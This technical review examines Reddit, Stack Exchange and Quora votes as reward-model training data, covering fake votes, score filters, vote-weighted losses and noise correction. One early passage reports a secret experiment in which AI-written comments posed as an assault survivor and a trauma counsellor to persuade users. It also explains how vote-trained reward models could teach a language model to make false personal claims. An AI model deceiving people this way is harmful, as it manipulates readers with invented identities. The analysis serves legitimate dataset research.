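Revoking fake votes doesn't fully restore the score a comment would have had. Suppose 20 fake upvotes move a comment to the top of the page, where it collects 15 more genuine upvotes than it would have received lower down. When Reddit revokes the 20, the other 15 remain. They come from real people who read the comment and liked it, so Reddit has no reason to treat them as fraud.

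A dataset records scores from when its creators downloaded them, so it keeps any votes that the site later revokes. Waiting a few weeks before collecting a page gives the forum time to find fake votes. A developer could also download the scores twice and set aside any pair of answers whose label changed because one of them lost points. Ordinary late downvotes would cause some of those changes, but a label that flips so easily was unreliable anyway.

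### Machine-written answers

Answers written by language models would be a problem even without fake votes, since real readers may upvote them sincerely. In the best-known example, the moderators of r/changemyview announced in April 2025 that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments on the subreddit for several months. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reprints part of the announcement, which calls the experiment unauthorised.

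The researchers used 34 accounts to post about 1,700 comments, according to Ho (2025). Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the accounts, hiding their comments from other users without telling the account holders. The other 13, more than a third of the total, got past Reddit's filters in those two weeks.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that in some comments the bots posed as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A draft of the study found the AI comments three to six times more persuasive than those written by people, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The finding is about changed minds, and a comment can change one person's mind without earning many upvotes, but readers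 who find a comment convincing are likely to upvote it.

Votes like these would teach a reward model to give higher rewards to claims of personal experience. For example, a comment that begins "As a trauma counsellor" might beat a more careful one because readers trust the writer's experience. The voters are honest, and their judgement would be reasonable if the claim were true. A language model trained with this reward model learns to make such claims, which are false whenever it makes them. People also lie about themselves on forums, but a language model can make false claims in thousands of comments at almost no cost.

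SHP includes pairs from r/changemyview, but none contain comments from the Zurich experiment, because the dataset stops before 2023. A newer collection from the same subreddit could include some, unless Reddit or the moderators had removed them first.

#### How much text is machine-written

A single experiment with 1,700 comments would hardly affect a large dataset. The overall share of machine-written text matters more, but it is hard to measure. Cui (2026) reports in *Scrolling through ghosts* that a tool from GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, flagged as machine-written more than 18% of the 43 million social media posts it had scanned since mid-July 2026. It flagged 42% of the posts from LinkedIn.

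These figures depend on the detector's accuracy and on which posts people happened to scan. The gap between LinkedIn and the average also shows that sites differ, so the 18% is a poor estimate for Reddit or Stack Exchange. Even within Reddit, the share probably differs between a subreddit for product advice and r/askhistorians, where moderators expect sources. A developer would need to measure the share separately for each community in the dataset.

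Reddit prohibits people from using scripts or AI agents to create accounts in bulk. It now puts an "App" label on accounts that use automation in permitted ways, so dataset builders can leave out their comments. But the label applies to accounts, so it doesn't identify chatbot answers that people copy and post under their own names.

#### Whether honest votes on machine text are useful

Honest votes on machine-written forum answers could improve a reward model, because those answers are closer than human-written ones to the text it will later score. Rosset and colleagues suspected that their model, trained on Stack Exchange votes, judged machine-written answers badly partly because the style was unfamiliar.

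The benefit depends on voters noticing when such an answer is wrong. A person who doesn't know a subject will often write a short or hesitant answer, which warns the reader, but a language model can write a fluent, well-organised answer whether or not it is correct. Readers who have learned to treat fluency as a sign of knowledge may upvote more wrong answers, even if they vote as carefully as before.

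Unmarked machine text also undermines pairs like those of Anthropic and *LLUMI*, which rank a forum comment above a language model's reply. If another language model wrote the comment, the label reflects no advantage of human writing, and the reward model learns to prefer one model's style over the other's.

Restricting a dataset to answers from before 2023 avoids nearly all of this text. But the dataset then has no answers about anything that has happened since, and more of its advice goes out of date each year.

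## Filtering pairs by source, score and margin

A cut-off date is one of several simple filters that need only the public data. Dataset builders also choose which communities to use, set a minimum score for answers and a minimum score gap between paired answers, limit how many pairs one page can supply, and leave out certain authors.

| Filter | Typical setting | What it targets | What it misses |
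|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of communities | Moderated sites where people ask for help | Votes for jokes or shared opinions | Position bias and herding |
| Minimum score | 2 or 10 on Reddit | Abuse, spam and answers that few people saw | Popular wrong answers |
| Minimum margin or ratio | One score at least twice the other | Accidental and careless votes | Position bias, herding and large brigades |
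| Cap on pairs per page | 5 | One misjudged comment spoiling dozens of labels | Errors in the remaining pairs |
| Excluded authors | Known bots, deleted accounts, moderators | Comments that aren't ordinary answers | Votes cast by bots |
| Cut-off date | Before 2023 | Answers written by language models | Advice that has gone out of date |

### Choosing the source

Of these filters, the choice of forum has the largest measured effect on reward models. Before building WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also trained a model on Mathematics Stack Exchange alone. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model judged correctly. None of the test labels came from forum votes.

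| Training data | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Checkable answers (PPE) | Chatbot Arena choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 62.1 | 62.8 |
| Mathematics Stack Exchange only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.4 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

The reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes scored higher than the Reddit and Quora models on every test. It also beat ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, on Chatbot Arena choices and RMB. The Reddit model scored eight points higher than the Quora model on RewardBench but well below it on Chatbot Arena choices and RMB, so neither is clearly second best. The researchers drew two answers at random from each post, so the results don't show how much better Reddit would do with carefully chosen subreddits and a timestamp rule.

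The choice of site within Stack Exchange hardly matters. Wang and colleagues also tried oversampling Stack Overflow questions with rare tags to make the subjects more varied, and no result changed by more than 1.5 points.

Subreddits differ more, and researchers usually choose them by judgement. Askell and colleagues chose 50 subreddits for Anthropic's Reddit pairs, including r/Showerthoughts and r/mildlyinteresting, where voters probably reward wit or novelty more than helpfulness. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, because it overlapped with one of their fine-tuning datasets.

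Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) also compared sources in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, but they measured language models instead of reward models. They trained Tülu 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, directly on 500,000 pairs from either SHP-2 or Stack Exchange. Its average score across six kinds of benchmark was 56.8 before this training, 56.9 after SHP-2 and 57.8 after Stack Exchange. The difference came mainly from truthfulness, which rose from 56.6 to 62.2 with SHP-2 and to 67.4 with Stack Exchange. SHP-2 includes some Stack Exchange pairs, so the comparison may understate the gap between Reddit and Stack Exchange.

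Both datasets lowered the model's coding score by about five points. The training method may have caused part of this loss. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on 61,000 Stack Exchange pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, the coding score rose slightly, from 45.1 to 46.4. Direct training on the same pairs lowered the score from 45.1 to 42.4.

Direct training on the same number of pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-written answers rated by GPT-4, raised the overall average to 61.0. For this language model, replacing forum votes with AI ratings therefore helped more than switching forums, even though the UltraFeedback set was only about an eighth of the size.

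### Minimum scores

A minimum score removes answers that few people saw or liked. Fein and colleagues set a minimum of 10 for LitBench, while SHP's minimum is 2. The higher minimum makes a pair's scores less sensitive to a few odd votes, but it favours busy pages and early answers.

Applying the minimum to both answers can also remove some of the clearest pairs. If one comment on a busy page has a score of 60 and another has 1, SHP discards the pair because of the second comment, although readers very likely preferred the first. For their Stack Exchange data, Rosset and colleagues required only that at least one answer on the page have a positive score, so their reward model could also learn from answers that voters disliked.

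Some evidence supports preferring high-scoring pairs, though it doesn't come from votes. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of scored pairs with similar margins but different overall scores. Language models trained on pairs scored 9 and 7, for example, did better than those trained on pairs scored 3 and 1, and the highest-scoring set beat the lowest by 9.35 points overall. The paper's explanation is that two competent answers give a clearer lesson than two poor ones.

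This may not carry over to reward models trained on votes. The scores in *AIR* rate the answers, whereas a Reddit score also depends on how many people visited the page. The study also trained language models directly on the pairs. Those models learn to produce text like the preferred answer, so its quality is especially important. A reward model only has to tell the answers apart, and it will need to recognise poor ones when it scores a language model's output.

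### Minimum margins and ratios

The margin is the difference between two scores, and the ratio is the higher score divided by the lower. A filter based on one can keep pairs that a filter based on the other would discard. Reddit scores of 4 and 2 have a margin of 2 and a ratio of 2, while scores of 121 and 101 have a margin of 20 but a ratio of about 1.2.

Suppose readers like both comments equally and nobody downvotes, so each upvote is equally likely to go to either comment. Excluding automatic upvotes, the first pair has four votes, split 3 to 1, and the second has 220, split 120 to 100. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 63% of the time for the first pair and about 20% of the time for the second. The second pair is better evidence of a real preference, but a filter requiring a ratio of 2 keeps the first and discards the second.

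A minimum score helps by removing the smallest counts. LitBench's "25% gap" is a share of the winner's upvotes, so the winner must have at least 1.33 times as many upvotes as the loser. With the minimum of 10 upvotes, a winning story needs at least 14. But if 24 votes fell at random on two stories, they would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 10 more than half the time. The filter is therefore fairly weak for pairs near the threshold, though most pairs with far more votes are safer.

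Large margins don't rule out systematic bias. The equally good answers in the earlier example, with scores of 70 and 30, would pass a ratio filter of 2, and so would the pair that a brigade changed from 14 and 3 to 2 and 15. Margin and ratio filters mostly remove random errors, so the errors that remain are more likely to have a common cause, which a reward model may be able to learn.

#### Why two experiments disagree

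Stanford fine-tuned FLAN-T5-xl as a reward model on pairs from r/askculinary with a ratio of at least 2, using no more than five pairs per post. On test pairs with ratios below 3.5, this model was more accurate than one trained without the two limits, and it did about as well on the rest. The limits therefore helped with fairly close pairs, even though they left only clearer ones for training.

Wang and colleagues found little benefit from larger margins on Stack Exchange. They sorted pairs into four groups by margin and trained a reward model on each.

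| Margin | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | Checkable answers (PPE) | Chatbot Arena choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 75.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| 3–5 | 84.2 | 76.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| 6–10 | 85.5 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| 11 or more | 85.2 | 74.2 | 71.1 | 60.5 | 62.5 |

They conclude that the margin makes no significant difference. That holds for the averages across the five tests, which all lie between 70.3 and 71.3, but not for every test. Going from the narrowest margins to the widest raises accuracy on RewardBench by 5.3 points and lowers it on RM-Bench by 4.1. The decline on RM-Bench continues through all four groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though only repeated training runs could rule it out. A developer who checked only one of these benchmarks could conclude that filtering for wide margins helps or that it hurts, depending on the benchmark.

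The two experiments can both be right because they differ in several ways:

- **The measure.** Stack Exchange scores of 2 and 1 belong in the narrowest group, although their ratio is 2. Scores of 50 and 30 belong in the widest group but would fail Stanford's filter.
- **The cap.** Stanford limited the pairs per post at the same time as the ratio, so some of the improvement may have come from the cap. WorldPM's method draws two answers per post, which already prevents one page from supplying dozens of pairs.
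- **The test.** Stanford tested its model on votes from the same subreddit. Clearer training pairs may teach a model more about that community's taste, which would not necessarily help on WorldPM's outside tests.
- **The forum.** Stack Exchange restricts who can vote and moderates answers strictly, so a lead of one or two votes there may mean more than the same lead on Reddit.
- **The model and the amount of data.** Stanford's model, with 3 billion parameters, was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter one Wang and colleagues used to compare forums. The subreddit also had only 45,710 training pairs before filtering, which gives random errors less chance to average out.

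No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Still, the practical case for a margin filter is weaker on Stack Exchange, where most answers have fewer than 10 upvotes. Keeping only pairs with margins of 11 or more would discard most of the data, and WorldPM's results suggest the discarded pairs are about as useful as the rest.

Results from other kinds of preference data are also mixed. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant left out comparisons in which a paid annotator expressed only the weakest available preference. Researchers tested different minimum margins on 1,000 questions for *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese dataset scored by language models. Results generally improved up to a margin of 2.0 and then declined, which suggests that a filter can be too strict as well as too loose. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*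 (2026) argues that close pairs are worth keeping if the training method handles them properly.

### Caps per page, excluded authors and dates

A cap on pairs per page keeps a few busy pages from dominating a dataset. Without a cap, a page with 50 usable answers can supply over 120 times as many pairs as one with five. Position bias is also strongest on pages with many answers, so a cap reduces the share of pairs most affected by it.

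Askell and colleagues took one pair from each Stack Exchange question. SHP users conventionally keep at most five pairs per post. Rosset and colleagues kept all of a page's pairs but sampled by question, so that long threads did not appear more often than short ones. With this method, a misjudged answer can still affect every pair that includes it.

A cap of five doesn't fully solve that problem either, because the same answer can appear in all five pairs. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses scores from a model instead of votes, keeps at most four pairs per prompt and uses each response at most twice. The second limit would also help with forum data, since one wrong score could spoil at most two labels. But the paper also selects the pairs with the largest margins. With forum votes, this would favour answers that had gained most from position and herding,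 so selecting at random would be safer.

Filters on authors remove comments that don't work as ordinary answers. SHP excludes comments by moderators, who often post notices, and by the author of the question, who may reply only to thank people. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes older rules for Reddit text, which removed comments by known bots and comments marked as deleted, along with every reply beneath them. The rule against known bots misses bots that pass as human.

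LitBench uses older stories for training and takes its test stories from after 2 January 2023, so that the two sets don't overlap and some language models can't have seen the test stories before. This makes sense for a test, but every test story appeared after ChatGPT's release, so some may be machine-written. *EnGRICH* still used all 2,480 test pairs in October 2026.

### Weighting pairs by their votes

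A filter gives full weight to a pair just above its threshold and no weight to one just below it. The alternative is to keep every pair and use the vote counts to set how large a difference in reward the model should learn.

Rosset and colleagues did this in 2023 by giving each pair a target gap, equal to the base-10 logarithm of its vote ratio. If one answer has ten times as many votes as the other, the reward model has to score it at least 1 higher. Their loss for a pair is

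L = max(0, g − [r(preferred) − r(rejected)]),

where g is the target gap. The loss falls to zero once the model reaches the gap, so the pair then has no further effect on training. For scores of 15 and 14, the target is only 0.03, which the model can reach almost immediately.

They report that this choice of gap worked best, but votes alone were still not enough. The small reward model trained this way agreed with annotators on only 38.3% of pairs and also had trouble recognising irrelevant answers. Rosset and colleagues mixed each question's answers with about 40 answers to related questions and measured how high the model ranked the most upvoted one, on a scale where 100 means always first. The score rose from 31.2 to 64.3 after they added such mismatched answers to the training data. A model can't learn this distinction well from votes, because people rarely post answers to a different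 question.

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, replaced the usual label with a probability. An ordinary label tells the model that the higher-scoring answer should win 100% of the time. VPO instead uses

t = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two answers' vote counts and c is a constant, which they set to 1. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It starts from the assumption that either answer could be better, treats each vote as one person's choice between the two, and takes the average of the probabilities that remain plausible. The constant works like c extra votes for each answer, which keeps a handful of real votes from producing an extreme target.

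The loss for a pair is then

L = −t log σ(Δ) − (1 − t) log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the reward difference and σ is again the sigmoid function. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = t, which gives Δ = ln[(v₁ + c) / (v₂ + c)]. VPO therefore also aims for the logarithm of a vote ratio, with a small correction for low counts. Unlike the gap that Rosset and colleagues used, it pulls the model back if the reward difference becomes too large.

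| Scores | Ordinary target | VPO target | Reward difference under VPO | Gap from the base-10 vote ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | 1 | 0.91 | 2.32 | 1.05 |
| 14 and 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 15 and 14 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

VPO's targets make misclicks much less harmful. If someone presses the wrong arrow and turns scores of 15 and 14 into 13 and 14, an ordinary label reverses completely, but VPO's target for the first answer only falls from 0.52 to 0.48.

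But the formula assumes that every voter compared the two answers, while many people who upvote the first never read the second. It also doesn't correct for position or herding, so the equally good answers with scores of 70 and 30 get a target of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.50. The ordinary target of 1 would be even further off.

#### Results on Reddit votes

Cho and colleagues tested VPO on SHP by training language models directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each model's answers with those from the same model before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the preference-trained model won. The method in the middle row serves as a control because it makes every label less certain by the same amount, without using the vote counts.

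| Target for the preferred answer | Pythia 2.8B, SHP questions | Pythia 2.8B, general questions | LLaMA 7B, SHP questions | LLaMA 7B, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 52.9 | 55.9 | 42.1 | 32.7 |
| Always 0.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 48.4 | 52.1 |
| Set by votes (VPO) | 53.4 | 57.1 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

VPO did best in every column. On Pythia, its lead over ordinary labels was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 1.5 to 2 points. On LLaMA, the gains were large, but a constant target of 0.7 produced most of them. Using the vote counts added about three points on each set of questions.

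The LLaMA results also look weaker when adjusted for length. The model trained with VPO then won 41.4% of comparisons on SHP questions and 49.6% on general ones, so it was no better than before preference training. The model trained on ordinary hard labels did much worse, at 28.0% and 24.2%. VPO's main benefit here was avoiding most of the damage caused by training on hard labels.

Weighting pairs by votes can also strengthen a length bias in the votes. In SHP, preferred answers with a large voting gap averaged 529 units of length, compared with 462 for those with a small gap. VPO gives the pairs with a large gap more influence, and models trained with it wrote longer answers than models trained with ordinary labels. On UltraFeedback, where the clearly preferred answers were shorter, models trained with VPO wrote shorter answers.

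#### What came after VPO

Later methods keep VPO's form of loss but take the probabilities from other sources. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) gets them from language-model judges, for example by asking the same question several times and averaging the replies. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a model's estimated probabilities for comparisons that no evaluator has judged. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns how much weight to give each pair during training, so it needs no vote counts.

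This shift probably reflects the current use of machine-written answers, which don't come with votes. For forum data, a developer could still combine VPO with the timestamp rule by moving the target towards 0.5 when the winning answer was posted much earlier than the other. There appears to be no published test of this combination, or of VPO's targets in a separate reward model trained on forum votes.

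## Filtering with a reward model, and training that tolerates wrong labels

Reward-model filtering uses the text of the answers, which filters based on vote scores, dates and authors ignore. An existing reward model scores both answers in a pair, and the developer discards the pair if the vote label disagrees with the model's scores. This can catch a popular wrong answer that passes every other filter. But the remaining labels all match one model's scores, so it is hard to tell whether the filter removed mistakes or only preferences that the model had not learned.

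A developer can also keep the doubtful pairs and change the training so that wrong labels do less damage. Researchers published several such methods in 2026, but tested them almost entirely on data that didn't come from forums.

### Filtering Quora and Stack Exchange

Early in the WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues assumed that forum votes were very noisy and put considerable effort into cleaning them. They scored pairs from Quora and Stack Exchange with Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and dropped every pair in which it preferred the answer with fewer votes. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the remaining pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that Qwen2.5 judged correctly after training without and with the filter.

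| Forum | Chatbot Arena choices | Checkable answers (PPE) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 → 62.2 | 57.7 → 62.9 | 66.1 → 76.1 | 69.0 → 85.4 | 60.9 → 74.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 → 63.5 | 62.1 → 64.1 | 76.7 → 76.3 | 84.4 → 84.9 | 72.5 → 73.5 |

Filtering raised average accuracy across the five tests by 9.4 points for Quora and 0.8 for Stack Exchange, which left the two forums with nearly equal accuracy. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control, which leaves less for a filter to remove. They do not report what share of each forum's pairs the filter removed, which would help test this explanation.

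They repeated the experiment with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs and a second filter, Athene-70B-RM. The last two rows of the next table give the filters' own scores.

| Model | Chatbot Arena choices | Checkable answers (PPE) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all pairs | 63.1 | 63.2 | 75.6 | 85.9 | 74.0 |
| Trained on pairs Athene kept | 63.7 | 65.1 | 77.1 | 86.0 | 75.3 |
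| Trained on pairs Qwen kept | 63.1 | 65.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 | 75.9 |
| Trained on pairs both kept | 63.6 | 65.5 | 77.5 | 85.7 | 75.6 |
| Athene itself | 66.4 | 70.5 | 80.7 | 88.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen itself | 63.7 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 91.9 | 84.5 |

Either filter raised the average by a little over one point, and using both did no better than using Qwen alone. The gains were clearest on checkable answers, at about two points, but the filters themselves scored five to seven points higher. Going from 800,000 to 2 million unfiltered pairs raised the average by 0.7 points, about as much as filtering did.

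### Whether the discarded labels were wrong

Wang and colleagues then trained models on the pairs that the filter would discard. They grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference between Qwen-2.5-72B-RM's score for the voters' choice and its score for the other answer, and trained a separate model on each group. A negative difference means that the filter scored the voters' choice lower.

| Filter's score gap in favour of the voters' choice | Chatbot Arena choices | Checkable answers (PPE) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
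|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 | 62.8 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| 1.6 to 2.8 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 76.9 | 85.7 | 75.8 |
| 0.7 to 1.6 | 63.4 | 64.1 | 76.4 | 84.3 | 74.9 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 84.5 | 74.0 |
| −1.6 to 0 | 38.1 | 36.0 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 23.7 |
| −10 to −1.6 | 37.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 | 15.8 | 24.6 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models trained on discarded pairs had learned nearly the opposite of the preferences the tests measure. Reversing all their choices would raise their RewardBench scores to 79.7% and 84.2%, not far below those of the models trained on the other pairs.

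Wang and colleagues conclude that both sets of pairs contain equally strong signals that point in opposite directions. They think the filter keeps the pairs that fit the reward model's pattern of judgement, so a model trained on those pairs adopts the same pattern. They argue that researchers should not assume forum data is noisy. They would treat contradictory votes as genuine human preferences and let a model find what the votes have in common.

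Another interpretation is that the filter removed many wrong labels. The tests with checkable answers support this, because whether a mathematics answer is correct is not a matter of taste. If the filter only enforced a taste unrelated to correctness, such as a liking for headings, models trained on either the agreeing or the discarded pairs would score about 50% on these tests. The models trained on agreeing pairs scored 62–65%, and those trained on discarded pairs scored 35–36%. Training on the discarded labels therefore pushes a model towards incorrect answers, which is a good reason not to rely on them, whatever the voters meant by their votes.

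But the low scores don't measure how many of the votes were wrong. The filter keeps the pairs whose labels match its own choice and discards the rest, so even if the votes had been coin flips, about half would match by luck. A model trained on those pairs would learn to choose as the filter does, and a model trained on the discarded pairs would learn the reverse. The table would look much the same, so it is mainly evidence about the filter, whose choices evidently correlate strongly with correctness.

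On RMB, the model trained on the pairs that Qwen kept scored 76.9%, while Qwen itself scored 72.3%. The voters' agreement with Qwen can't explain this improvement, so it isn't evidence that the votes added something of their own. Reversing the choices of the model trained on the most strongly discarded pairs gives 77.0%, and those reversed labels match Qwen's judgments and contradict the votes.

#### When the filter is more accurate than the voters

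How many of the discarded labels are wrong depends on whether the filter or the voters are more accurate on that forum's questions. The table shows the results for votes of different accuracy, assuming that the filter picks the better answer in 80% of pairs and that its errors are unrelated to the voters' errors.

| Vote labels that are right | Pairs dropped | Wrong labels among dropped pairs | Wrong labels among kept pairs |
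|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 44% | 73% | 14% |
| 70% | 38% | 63% | 10% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 26% | 31% | 3% |

In every row, the filter removes 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones. If the voters are more accurate than the filter, most of the labels it removes are right, but the remaining data is cleaner than before.

This is also why the small gain on Stack Exchange is weak evidence that its labels were clean. Filtering could have cut the error rate from 30% to 10% and still made little difference, because random errors mostly average out over 800,000 pairs. The large gain on Quora suggests that its labels had errors that don't average out, such as votes for entertaining answers. It could also mean that the filter supplied most of the useful signal, in which case the model learned more from Qwen-2.5-72B-RM than from Quora's users.

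Real filters probably do worse than the table implies, because reward models and voters share some biases, such as a tendency to favour longer answers. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 pairs, both prefer an answer that is longer but worse. The filter keeps all ten because the reward model agrees with the votes. If it drops 38 of the other pairs, these ten grow from 10% of the data to 16%.

Wang and colleagues themselves do not always accept a human preference as genuine. In one Chatbot Arena comparison they describe, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The visitor preferred an answer that claimed to prove the false statement over one that gave this counterexample. WorldPM scored the answer with the counterexample higher, and Wang and colleagues count the visitor's choice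 as an error. A Stack Exchange vote for a false proof should also count as an error.

Experts could settle much of the disagreement by judging a sample of the discarded pairs without seeing the votes or the filter's scores. Until someone does this, the case for leaving Stack Exchange data unfiltered is mostly practical. Filtering it requires running a very large reward model on every pair and improves accuracy by only about one point. For Quora, the benefit is large enough to justify the computation.

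### An estimate that half of SHP is mislabelled

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate of noise in forum votes in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspicious labels, on five preference datasets. It flagged 47.8% of the labels in SHP, 39.0% in Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, and between 1.4% and 6.1% in the other three.

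These figures can't be rates of random error. If 47.8% of SHP's labels had been flipped at random, even a perfect judge of Reddit's preferences could predict only 52.2% of the recorded labels. Stanford's model predicts 72–73% of SHP's held-out labels, so the random flip rate can't be much above 28%. The total error rate could be higher if many of the errors are systematic, because a model can learn to predict those.

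The format of the data may explain much of the estimate. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from single answers labelled good or bad, whereas SHP labels only compare pairs of comments. A comment with a score of 50 is preferred to one with 20 but not to one with 100, so converting these comparisons to single labels would mark the same comment good in one place and bad in another. If Pan and colleagues converted SHP this way, many of the flagged labels may be contradictions created by the conversion. The three datasets with low estimates all come with ratings of individual answers, which fits this explanation.

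### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Loss correction keeps every pair and changes what the model learns from it. Suppose chance flips each label with a known probability e. For any pair, the reward model has one loss if the recorded label is right and another if the label should be reversed. Call these L(recorded) and L(reversed). The corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × L(recorded) − e × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2e).

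The formula comes from requiring the corrected loss, averaged over random label flips, to equal the loss on the true label.

In the earlier example of a model that scores answer A higher than B by 1, the ordinary losses were 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected losses are 0.19 and 1.44. If the true label favours A, the dataset records it correctly 90% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss without noise.

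The corrected losses vary more from pair to pair, especially when the flip rate is high. At 40%, the losses in the same example become −1.69 and 3.31. A developer needs many more pairs to average out swings this large, so loss correction doesn't restore the information that the flips destroyed.

With plenty of data, correction mainly restores the size of the gaps between rewards, since uniform random flips don't change which answer gets the higher reward. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so it would gain little from correction.

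If the assumed flip rate is too high, the corrected preference can exceed 100%. Suppose the better answer wins 82% of the recorded comparisons. With a true flip rate of 10%, the corrected preference is (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 90%. If the developer assumes a rate of 20%, the result is (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 103%. No reward difference corresponds to a probability above 100%, so training keeps pushing the two rewards further apart. The flip rate for forum votes is unknown and differs between narrow and wide vote margins.

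### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Reweighting keeps the same loss function but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight, so that suspicious labels affect the model less. In the example where flips reduce a 90% preference to 82%, the odds in favour of the better answer fall from 9 to about 4.6. Giving labels for that answer twice the weight of labels against it restores the original odds almost exactly. However, it is hard to tell which labels should get the lower weight.

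*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* describes a way to weight preference pairs without any clean labels. A small network sets each pair's weight from the rewards implied by the language model being trained. To check the weights, the method translates a question from English to Chinese and back, then tests whether the model still prefers the same answer. The network learns to set weights that make these preferences stable.

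The researchers flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random in two datasets. With 20% flipped, the average weight in a summarisation dataset was 0.72 for intact pairs and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. In a dialogue dataset, also with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely separated intact pairs from flipped ones. The method still did better than ordinary training on the dialogues, winning 41% of comparisons and losing 17%, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

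The translation test can detect a preference that changes when the question is reworded, but it can't detect a consistent mistake. For example, a model that has learned from votes to favour long answers will still favour them after the rewording.

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues propose alongside their noise estimates, instead compares each label with the labels of similar answers. It matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions, and penalizes a match more if the texts differ or if the label contradicts the prediction. It leaves the data with the highest penalties unmatched, so that data doesn't affect the update. The share it leaves out equals the estimated share of wrong labels, so on SHP it would ignore nearly half of the data.

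Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the datasets with the lowest estimated noise, after flipping 20% of the labels. On HelpSteer, the model explained 31% of the variation in clean labels, up from 9%. They did not train on SHP, and they acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow systematic patterns like those of clean ones.

Votes can create such patterns. Suppose short answers on a forum usually come first and collect extra upvotes, so that 58% of the labels on a certain kind of pair favour a short, worse answer. The other 42% are correct, but SelectiveRM would tend to discard them because they contradict most of the labels on similar pairs.

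### Using a small set of clean labels

Clean labels provide information that the noisy ones can't. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper with the same first author, use them to estimate a separate flip rate for each answer. Their method treats every answer as good or bad and has two rates, one for good answers marked bad and one for bad answers marked good. It works in four steps:

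1. A small network proposes both flip rates for each answer with a noisy label.
2. The method uses these rates to estimate the true label. If both are 10%, a recorded "good" becomes 1.125 and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.125, which average out to the true values of 1 and 0.
3. It compares the estimated labels with clean labels on similar answers, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.
4. It trains the reward model on all the noisy labels with the corrected loss, using each answer's own flip rates.

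Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training data clean and flipped labels in the rest with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows what share of the variation in clean test labels each reward model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
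| Correction with one flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Correction with a rate for each answer (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A single flip rate gave less than half of the improvement on every dataset except HelpSteer, where it gave slightly more than half. This matters for votes because their reliability varies greatly with the margin. The correction also helped when Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 0.665 without correction to 0.794 with CleanRM.

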